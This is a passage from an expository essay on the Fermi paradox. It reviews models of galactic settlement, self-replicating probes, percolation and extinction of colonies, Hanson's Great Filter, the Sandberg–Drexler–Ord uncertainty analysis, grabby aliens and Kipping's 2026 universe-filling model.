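Eric Jones, who later collected the recollections of Fermi's lunch, had already simulated settlement numerically in 1978. He too assumed that population growth drives it, but his settlement front moved at 6% of the speed of the ships, according to Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, or about 10%, according to Newman and Sagan. At these rates, ships travelling at 0.1c would fill the Galaxy in 10 to 17 million years. Jones concluded, like Hart, that no interstellar civilization had yet arisen, and he kept that view after further calculations in 1981 with a wider range of growth rates.

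Newman and Sagan attributed the gap to where the colonists came from. In Jones's simulations every full planet sends out ships, whereas in their model only planets near the front do, because those in the interior have no resources to spare. Yet their formula can come close to Jones's result without changing that assumption. With growth at 2% a year and emigration at the North American rate, it gives a front speed of about 0.01c, a tenth of the speed of a ship travelling at 0.1c. The dispute was therefore largely about whether settlers would multiply and move on as European colonists did.

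Wright and colleagues question the assumption, shared by Jones and by Newman and Sagan, that population growth drives settlement. A few shiploads of emigrants do not relieve an overcrowded planet, and the Europeans who first settled the Americas went in small numbers for social and political reasons, once they had the ships. Drake (1985) calculated that sending a kilogram to another star at 0.1c takes about seven million times as much energy as putting it into a colony near home, or a hundred million times if it has to brake. He took this as a reason to expect no large-scale interstellar settlement. It is at least a good reason to think that anyone who does settle other stars wants something other than room, in which case the birth rate at home need not limit how fast settlement spreads.

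Newman and Sagan also wrongly treated the stars as fixed. Their settlement front moves at little more than one kilometre a second, but neighbouring stars drift past one another at about 30 kilometres a second, so settled stars would carry their inhabitants outwards far faster than the model allows. Wright and colleagues considered ships that travel at only 10⁻⁴c, have a range of 33 light-years and leave each colony once every 10,000 years. Even these ships would populate the whole Galaxy within 100 million to a billion years, without population growth on mature colonies.

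### Would anyone build the probes?

In *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983), Sagan and Newman argued that Tipler's probes would eventually consume the Galaxy if they copied themselves without limit. If a 1,000-ton probe and its descendants doubled in number every century, their mass would equal that of all the Galaxy's stars after fewer than 120 doublings. In practice, the time needed to reach the stars would stretch this to millions of years. They concluded that a prudent civilization would build no such probes and would destroy any it found.

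Tipler had already proposed safeguards, and Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, defends them by comparing probes to cells. Exploring the Galaxy would take about 10¹¹ copies, one for each star. The cells of a human body divide about 10¹⁶ times in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Wiley concludes that the risk of a runaway probe would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer, even if engineers did nothing to reduce it. This estimate assumes that probes copy themselves as reliably as cells do. The consequences also differ, since a tumour normally dies with its host but one runaway probe could spread to every star.

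Even if nearly every civilization shared Sagan and Newman's fears, a single exception could fill the Galaxy with probes. Wright and colleagues raise the same objection to Newman and Sagan's suggestion that old civilizations outgrow colonization, which they consider an example of the monocultural fallacy. They add that even a single species would not continue to share the same culture. No government can hold all its colonies to a common policy when a message between them takes longer than a lifetime.

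Sagan and Newman expected civilizations to destroy one another's probes. One vigilant civilization could do this for all the others, but it would have to keep watch throughout the Galaxy. Wright and colleagues discuss a similar idea, a fleet of machines that hunts down all life, and point out that such a fleet would itself amount to a civilization spanning the Galaxy. Any explanation of this kind has to account for why we have not noticed the civilization or machines keeping watch.

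Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that mutant probes might limit the number of probes by preying on the others. Wiley answers that predators cannot catch probes flying away from them at full speed. A predator that arises to the east of the home planet may leave a region beyond it unexplored, but it cannot stop the probes heading west. In 2019 the astronomer Duncan Forgan applied the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey to probes moving through a network of stars. He found many stable outcomes in which large numbers of prey survived, and concluded that predation would not reduce the number of probes enough to explain why we see none.

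Sagan and Newman also appealed to the maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Tipler attacked the maxim in a letter to The New York Review of Books, calling it the slogan of the science writer Martin Gardner and saying that we do have some information about extraterrestrials. The maxim is a good reply to arguments about small probes, because nobody has searched for them properly, but a poor reply to arguments about settlers on Earth, because we could hardly miss them.

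### Colonies that never send ships

Geoffrey Landis, a physicist at NASA, proposed an explanation in 1998 that does not require civilizations to agree on anything. He used percolation theory, which describes how liquids seep through porous material. In his model, each new colony either settles every star within its reach or never sends out a ship. The outcome is random, and Landis put the probability of settling at one third.

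Suppose that the stars form a cubic grid, so that each has six neighbours within range. The home planet settles all six, and on average two of these colonies become colonizers while four stay at home. There is a 9% chance, (2/3)⁶, that all six stay at home and expansion ends there. If it continues, the colonizers increasingly find that the stars around them are already settled. On a very large grid, the outcome depends on whether the probability that a colony becomes a colonizer is above or below a critical value of about 0.31. Below that value, colonies that stay at home always end up enclosing the colonizers. Slightly above it, settlement can continue indefinitely but leaves large empty regions surrounded by stay-at-home colonies, and the Earth could lie in one of them. Landis's figure of one third is just above the critical value, so a slightly lower figure would mean that expansion always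 ends. At one third, at least 9% of stars have only stay-at-home neighbours and so remain empty for ever. If the probability were 0.6, that figure would be 0.4%.

Wiley mainly objects that Landis's colonies never die or change their policy. When he repeated the simulation with a probability of one third, expansion stopped as Landis had described. When he let colonies die after 20 steps, gaps opened in the walls, colonizers got out, and settlement reached the whole grid. A 1% chance at each step that a colony would change its policy had the same effect. Wiley concedes that if colonies die too quickly, the whole civilization disappears before it can fill the grid. Letting colonies change policy revives Hart's point about the Vegans. But Wiley showed only that settlers would reach every star at some time, and if colonies die, many stars may be empty at any given moment.

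### Settlements that die out

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues built a model around that possibility. In the model, ships have a limited range, the stars move, and only a fraction f of planetary systems is fit to settle. They call the scarcity of suitable worlds the Aurora effect, after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora* (2015), in which a planet is formally habitable but people cannot settle it. A colony with no suitable world in range has to wait until the motion of the stars brings one close enough.

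This does not stop the settlement front. The fastest stars carry colonies along at about 100 kilometres a second, so the front crosses the Galaxy within about 300 million years, however slow the ships are and however rare suitable worlds are. Walls like Landis's cannot last, because their stars drift apart. On this point the model supports Hart and Tipler against Newman and Sagan.

The gaps appear after the front has passed. Let X be the fraction of suitable systems with a living settlement, Tₗ the average time a settlement needs to launch a ship to another suitable world, including any wait for one to come into range, and Tₛ the average lifetime of a settlement. Then

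dX/dt = X(1 − X)/Tₗ − X/Tₛ.

New settlements appear at a rate proportional to X(1 − X), because each requires a settled system to launch from and an empty one to reach. Old settlements disappear at the rate X/Tₛ. The two rates balance when X = 1 − Tₗ/Tₛ. If settlements last ten times as long as the average wait, they occupy 90% of suitable systems. If they last only slightly longer than the wait, they occupy very few, and if they last less long than the wait, they eventually disappear from the Galaxy.

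Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues tested this in 117 simulations, each with 10,000 systems and ships that had a range of 10 light-years and travelled at 1% of the speed of light. They varied the lifetime of settlements and the share of suitable systems, then measured how likely a suitable system was to have gone at least a million years without settlers. The chance was close to zero where suitable worlds were common and settlements lasted long. With 3% of systems suitable and a settlement lifetime of a million years, it was about 10%, although by their formula about two thirds of suitable systems would be occupied at any time. In another simulation, where settlements survived only in clusters of a few dozen neighbouring systems that kept resettling one another, the chance was about 89%.

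They chose a million years because of the length of their simulations, not because geologists know that all traces of a settlement vanish by then. Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* gives a limit of "something like millions of years", since unmaintained technology will eventually break up or be buried. The choice greatly affects the result. Under the model's formula, a 10% chance of staying empty for one million years becomes one in ten billion for ten million years. For the clusters, the same formula lowers 89% to about 31%.

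Hart's Fact A, however, concerns only living settlers. In the example with 3% suitable systems, about a third of the suitable worlds are empty at any moment, so an empty Earth would be quite ordinary. This explanation rejects the one premise that Hart left undefended, that settlement is permanent. It also requires the settlers to disappear. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues count a settlement as dead even if it has only permanently lost interest in sending ships, but if its people were still living on Earth, Fact A would be false.

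The lifetimes are the weakest part of the explanation. For most suitable worlds to be empty, settlements must last less than twice as long as the average wait, and nobody has evidence that they would. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also gave every settlement in a simulation the same technology and average lifetime, but acknowledge that the most expansive settlements would probably dominate in a more realistic model. In a later simulation by Wright and others, described by Centauri Dreams, settlements last 100 million years and spread through the galaxy quickly, even though each launches at most one ship every 100,000 years.

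Earth may also never have been suitable for settlement, perhaps because its native life was incompatible with the settlers' biology or because settlers preferred to leave inhabited planets alone. In that case the settlement front would have passed Earth by, and Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues expect that many other stars would have technology we could detect.

This does little to explain the absence of Tipler's machines from the solar system, if they are in fact absent. They need asteroids or comets rather than a habitable planet, so nearly all systems would be suitable, and a probe with a range of 10 light-years would nearly always have another star within reach. The wait between launches would be little more than the copying time, which Tipler put at 100 years. If the machines in each system lasted a million years, only one system in 10,000 would be without them by the same formula. For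 half of all systems to be empty, the machines would have to die out, on average, within 200 years of arriving.

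## The Great Filter and the strength of the evidence, 1998 to 2026

Hart and Tipler used the absence of extraterrestrials to argue that we are alone. In *The Great Filter* (1998), the American economist Robin Hanson used it to ask how likely humanity is to spread across space. If no civilization has ever done so, he argued, at least one step on the way must be extremely improbable, and he called this obstacle the Great Filter. We may already have passed it, or it may lie ahead of us.

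### Hanson's nine steps

Hanson's list, which he did not intend to be complete, runs from a suitable star to large-scale expansion:

1. The right star system, including organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Humanity's present stage
9. An explosion of colonization

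Hanson bases his claim that nobody has completed the last step on more than Fact A. He also cites the natural appearance of the solar system, the nearby stars and other galaxies, which physicists can explain without any engineering. The visible universe has about 10²² stars, so he concludes that the chance of all nine steps being completed at a given star is not much more than 10⁻²². Tipler's limit of 10⁻¹¹ per star covered only our Galaxy.

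Let P be the chance that a star produces a civilization at our stage, and Q the chance that such a civilization goes on to expand. Hanson's argument requires P × Q to be at most about 10⁻²². If P alone is that small, Q can be high and our prospects good. If P is 10⁻¹², some ten billion civilizations have reached our stage, and Q can be no more than about 10⁻¹⁰. Hanson argued that the biologists who had offered plausible accounts of every past step and the technological optimists who expected our descendants to reach the stars could not all be right.

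He thought that most of the filter probably lay in biology, and showed that no single step had to be nearly impossible. Nine hard steps in evolution, one for the right planet and one for humanity's survival would make a large enough filter if the average chance of passing each was 1%, because the combined chance of passing all eleven would be 10⁻²². If humanity's survival is no easier than the average step, its chance is at most 1%.

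Hart had already argued that the main obstacle was the origin of life. In a chapter of *Extraterrestrials*, a book he edited with Ben Zuckerman, he supposed that life starts with one strand of DNA 600 units long. On generous assumptions, one random strand in 10⁹⁰ would work, and a planet could try at most 10⁶⁰ strands in ten billion years. The chance of life on a suitable planet is then 10⁻³⁰, and Hart thought the true figure was much lower. If life always arose, his other estimates would give half a million civilizations in the Galaxy, so this factor outweighs all the others. The result depends on his assumption that the first gene formed purely by chance. Hart admitted that some unknown process might arrange the units in a useful order, but he saw no reason to assume one when a rare origin of life already explained why we see nobody.

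### Good news and bad news

In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom hoped that space probes would find Mars completely sterile. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the filter is the origin of life, 30% that it is a later step in evolution and 10% that it lies ahead. If life also began independently on Mars, the origin of life cannot be the filter, and the chance that the filter lies ahead rises from 10% to 25%. A vertebrate fossil would also rule out most of the later steps, which is why Bostrom called such a find "by far the worst news ever printed". Hanson adds that we would learn little if life had spread from one planet to the other.

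Bostrom also argued that a filter ahead of us would have to stop virtually every civilization. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates because some civilizations would escape them. A collapse followed by recovery a thousand years later would be too short a delay to explain the silence. He thought the most likely candidate was a technology that nearly every advanced civilization discovers and that destroys almost all of them. The catastrophes he listed include nuclear war, engineered disease and a hostile artificial intelligence, although the last would explain the silence only if the machine did not itself spread through space.

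George Sai-Halasz had come to the opposite conclusion about alien life in a 1982 letter to Physics Today. He suggested that intelligent species might always destroy themselves before they could travel between the stars. If so, the "best possible news" would be evidence that somebody else exists, because it would mean we too might have a chance.

Whether finding extraterrestrial life is good news depends on whether that life had passed our stage. Bacteria, or the ruins of a civilization like ours, would show that the earlier steps are easier than we thought, but not that anyone survives the later ones. A civilization that had been transmitting for a million years would have survived the danger that worried Sai-Halasz. Hanson would still regard its signals as bad news for our chance of expanding, because the civilization would have lasted that long without visibly spreading across space.

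### A barrier that stops everyone

Hart's dismissal of self-destruction treats civilizations as independent of one another, and Hanson's calculation does the same for separate regions of space. To see how much this matters, suppose that the Galaxy has produced 10,000 civilizations, each with an independent 0.1% chance of settling the Earth. The probability of Fact A is then

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005.

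Anyone who started with even odds between 10,000 other civilizations and none should now favour none by more than 20,000 to one. But suppose there is also a 10% chance of a barrier that stops them all. The probability of Fact A becomes

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.10,

and the odds fall to ten to one. Adding more civilizations makes almost no difference, because the barrier would stop a million as easily as 10,000. Hart's inference is therefore only as strong as our confidence that no such barrier exists.

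If the 10,000 civilizations do exist, Fact A raises the probability of the barrier from 10% to more than 99.9%. A filter ahead of us would be a barrier of this kind, though it need not be fatal. Hanson mentions that fast travel between stars may be effectively impossible, even for intelligent machines. We could then survive for a long time but would have little prospect of leaving the solar system quickly.

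### Was an empty Galaxy ever surprising?

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord questioned whether we should have expected thousands of civilizations. People who use the Drake equation usually enter one best guess for each factor, which makes the product look far more certain than it is. Sandberg and his colleagues give an example with nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is 0.1, each star has a one-in-a-billion chance of having a civilization, and the chance that a galaxy of 100 billion stars has none is about 4×10⁻⁴⁴. When they drew the factors at random from the full range, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

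They then assigned ranges to the real factors. The range for the rate at which life begins was by far the widest, centred on one origin per habitable planet with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting mean number of civilizations in the Galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. Before taking the absence of extraterrestrials into account, they put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the Galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

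They chose such a wide range because calculations like Hart's, which assume a random search, can be far off. If a protein had to find its shape by random search, folding would take far longer than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has shaped them to do so. Nobody knows whether some other process gave the first genes comparable help.

Their result depends heavily on this range. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic value, they found a 41% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy, because 41% of the curve lies more than 11 orders of magnitude below its centre. If the standard deviation were five orders of magnitude instead of 50, the chance would be about 1%. An empty Galaxy is unsurprising because we know so little about how life begins, so better knowledge could make it surprising again.

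Sandberg and colleagues then calculated how different kinds of evidence change these probabilities:

| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization found among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization among 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement has reached our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

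The absence of settlement has by far the largest effect, but the calculation assumes that settlement is permanent. The 99.6% also does not allow for a barrier that stops every civilization. The paper treats that possibility separately, as a systematic failure, using the same formula as in the example of the 10,000 civilizations. If there is a 10% chance of such a barrier, and settlers would certainly have come without one, the 52% rises to only about 92%.

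On this account, some step in the chain is still very improbable, but it is probably behind us. The evidence lowers the median estimate for the origin of life by a factor of 7 to 10³⁷, but lowers the estimate for the lifetime of civilizations by a factor of about two at most. The absence of extraterrestrials is therefore very weak evidence that we will soon die out. Sandberg and colleagues note that this conclusion could fail if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life that arose independently on Mars could narrow it that much, so their argument does not remove Bostrom's reason for hoping to find none.

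### We could not have seen a settled Earth

If extraterrestrials had settled the Earth a hundred million years ago, human beings would probably never have evolved, and we would not be here to notice. Hart described a similar selection effect to explain how we can exist if life is so rare. For example, someone who watches a film of a coin landing heads 40 times in a row should suspect that the coin is biased, unless the film-maker recorded a trillion attempts and showed only the successful one.

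Fact A tells us almost nothing about how often settlers reach planets if the universe is large enough and observers like us can arise only on planets that settlers have missed. Suppose that settlers reach a typical planet once every 100 million years. The chance that the Earth escaped them for 4.5 billion years is e⁻⁴⁵, or about 3×10⁻²⁰. That small chance doesn't count against so high a rate, because a few planets will escape anyway, and all observers like us will find that nobody came before they evolved. Only the 300,000 years or so since our species appeared can count as evidence, and there is a 99.7% chance that no settlers would have arrived in that time.

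The selection effect does not apply to visitors who would have let us evolve. Machines mining the asteroid belt need not have disturbed life on Earth, so if astronomers could establish that there are none, the selection effect would not weaken that evidence. If settlement spreads slowly, we could also have evolved while settlers occupied nearby stars, so the absence of any sign of them is still evidence.

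### Grabby aliens and hard steps

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) built a model around the selection effect in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a fixed speed, visibly changes the space it controls and lasts until another displaces it. No civilization like ours can arise inside that space. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, anyone who sees it empty must have appeared early.

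The argument that we appeared early depends on the hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. In his 1998 essay, Hanson illustrated the model with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so the person almost always fails. In the rare successful attempts, the two hardest locks each take about 0.24 hours on average, although one is ten times harder than the other. The time a hard step took on Earth therefore does not show how hard it was.

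In this model, the chance of completing n hard steps within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. Most such life should therefore appear in the distant future, around small stars that outlive the Sun. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of it will appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays suitable for more than 50 billion years.

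Their explanation is that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe and will leave no room for latecomers. We would meet them in roughly 200 million to two billion years. We see none because they expand at close to the speed of light, so their light reaches a place only shortly before they do. Ivliev objects that machines might expand without visibly changing the space they occupy, which would make our failure to see a settlement front weaker evidence that there is none.

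The model also implies that we should expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our Galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations become grabby. So if quiet civilizations are common, most of them face a filter that we have yet to pass.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in Science Advances in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues criticize the model's assumption that life evolves independently of changes in its star and environment. They propose that the evolution of humans or something like them was more predictable or probable than the model implies. Hanson had conceded part of this in 1998, when he noted that complex cells could not become widespread until the oceans' iron had oxidized and oxygen could build up in the air. If the environment determined when we could evolve, we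 may not be early, and grabby aliens are no longer needed to explain why we seem to be. But easier past steps would also leave more of Hanson's filter ahead of us.

### Kipping's universe

Kipping avoids this dispute by leaving the evolution of life out of his 2026 model. He extends Tipler's argument to the whole universe with three parameters: the rate λ at which each galaxy launches a self-spreading expansion, the speed at which it spreads, and the earliest date at which anyone could launch one. A galaxy remains empty only if nobody in it has launched an expansion and none has arrived from elsewhere. If the expected number of such events is kλ, the chance that none has happened is exp(−kλ), so the filled fraction of the universe is

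f = 1 − exp(−kλ).

The constant k depends on the other two parameters and on the expansion of the universe. It grows roughly with the cube of the speed, because a civilization that spreads twice as far fills eight times the volume.

If expansions could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and travel at 0.1c, about one galaxy in a million would need to have launched one for half the universe to be full by now. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. If launches could not begin until 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, the requirement at 0.1c would rise to one galaxy in 240,000. Filling 99.9% of the universe takes only ten times as many launches as filling half of it.

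One galaxy in a million corresponds to about one star in 10¹⁷, a limit a million times stricter than Tipler's. But this limit applies only if expansions can cross between galaxies. At the density Kipping uses, galaxies are about 15 million light-years apart, so a typical crossing at 0.1c would take 150 million years. Nobody knows whether a machine could still work after such a voyage. The model also omits failures and short-lived colonies, which could leave gaps in settlement.

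Kipping considers two ways of allowing for the selection effect. One is the self-sampling assumption, under which we reason as if we were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. Even if 99.9% of the universe is full, all observers like us live in the remainder, so we learn almost nothing about f from finding ourselves in an empty region.

Under the self-indication assumption, we also give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. Kipping assumes that observers arise in proportion to λ and survive only in the empty fraction, so their number is proportional to λ exp(−kλ). This is greatest when kλ = 1, which favours a universe that is about 63% full. Beyond that point, additional launches reduce the number of observers by filling the space they need.

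Kipping's result depends on a fixed ratio of civilizations to launched expansions. If each civilization has a chance q of launching an expansion, the largest possible number of observers is proportional to 1/q. The self-indication assumption therefore favours a universe with many civilizations that almost never expand, which would put the filter ahead of us. The self-sampling assumption gives no such reason for pessimism. Kipping acknowledges that there is no definitive theory for reasoning about such cases.
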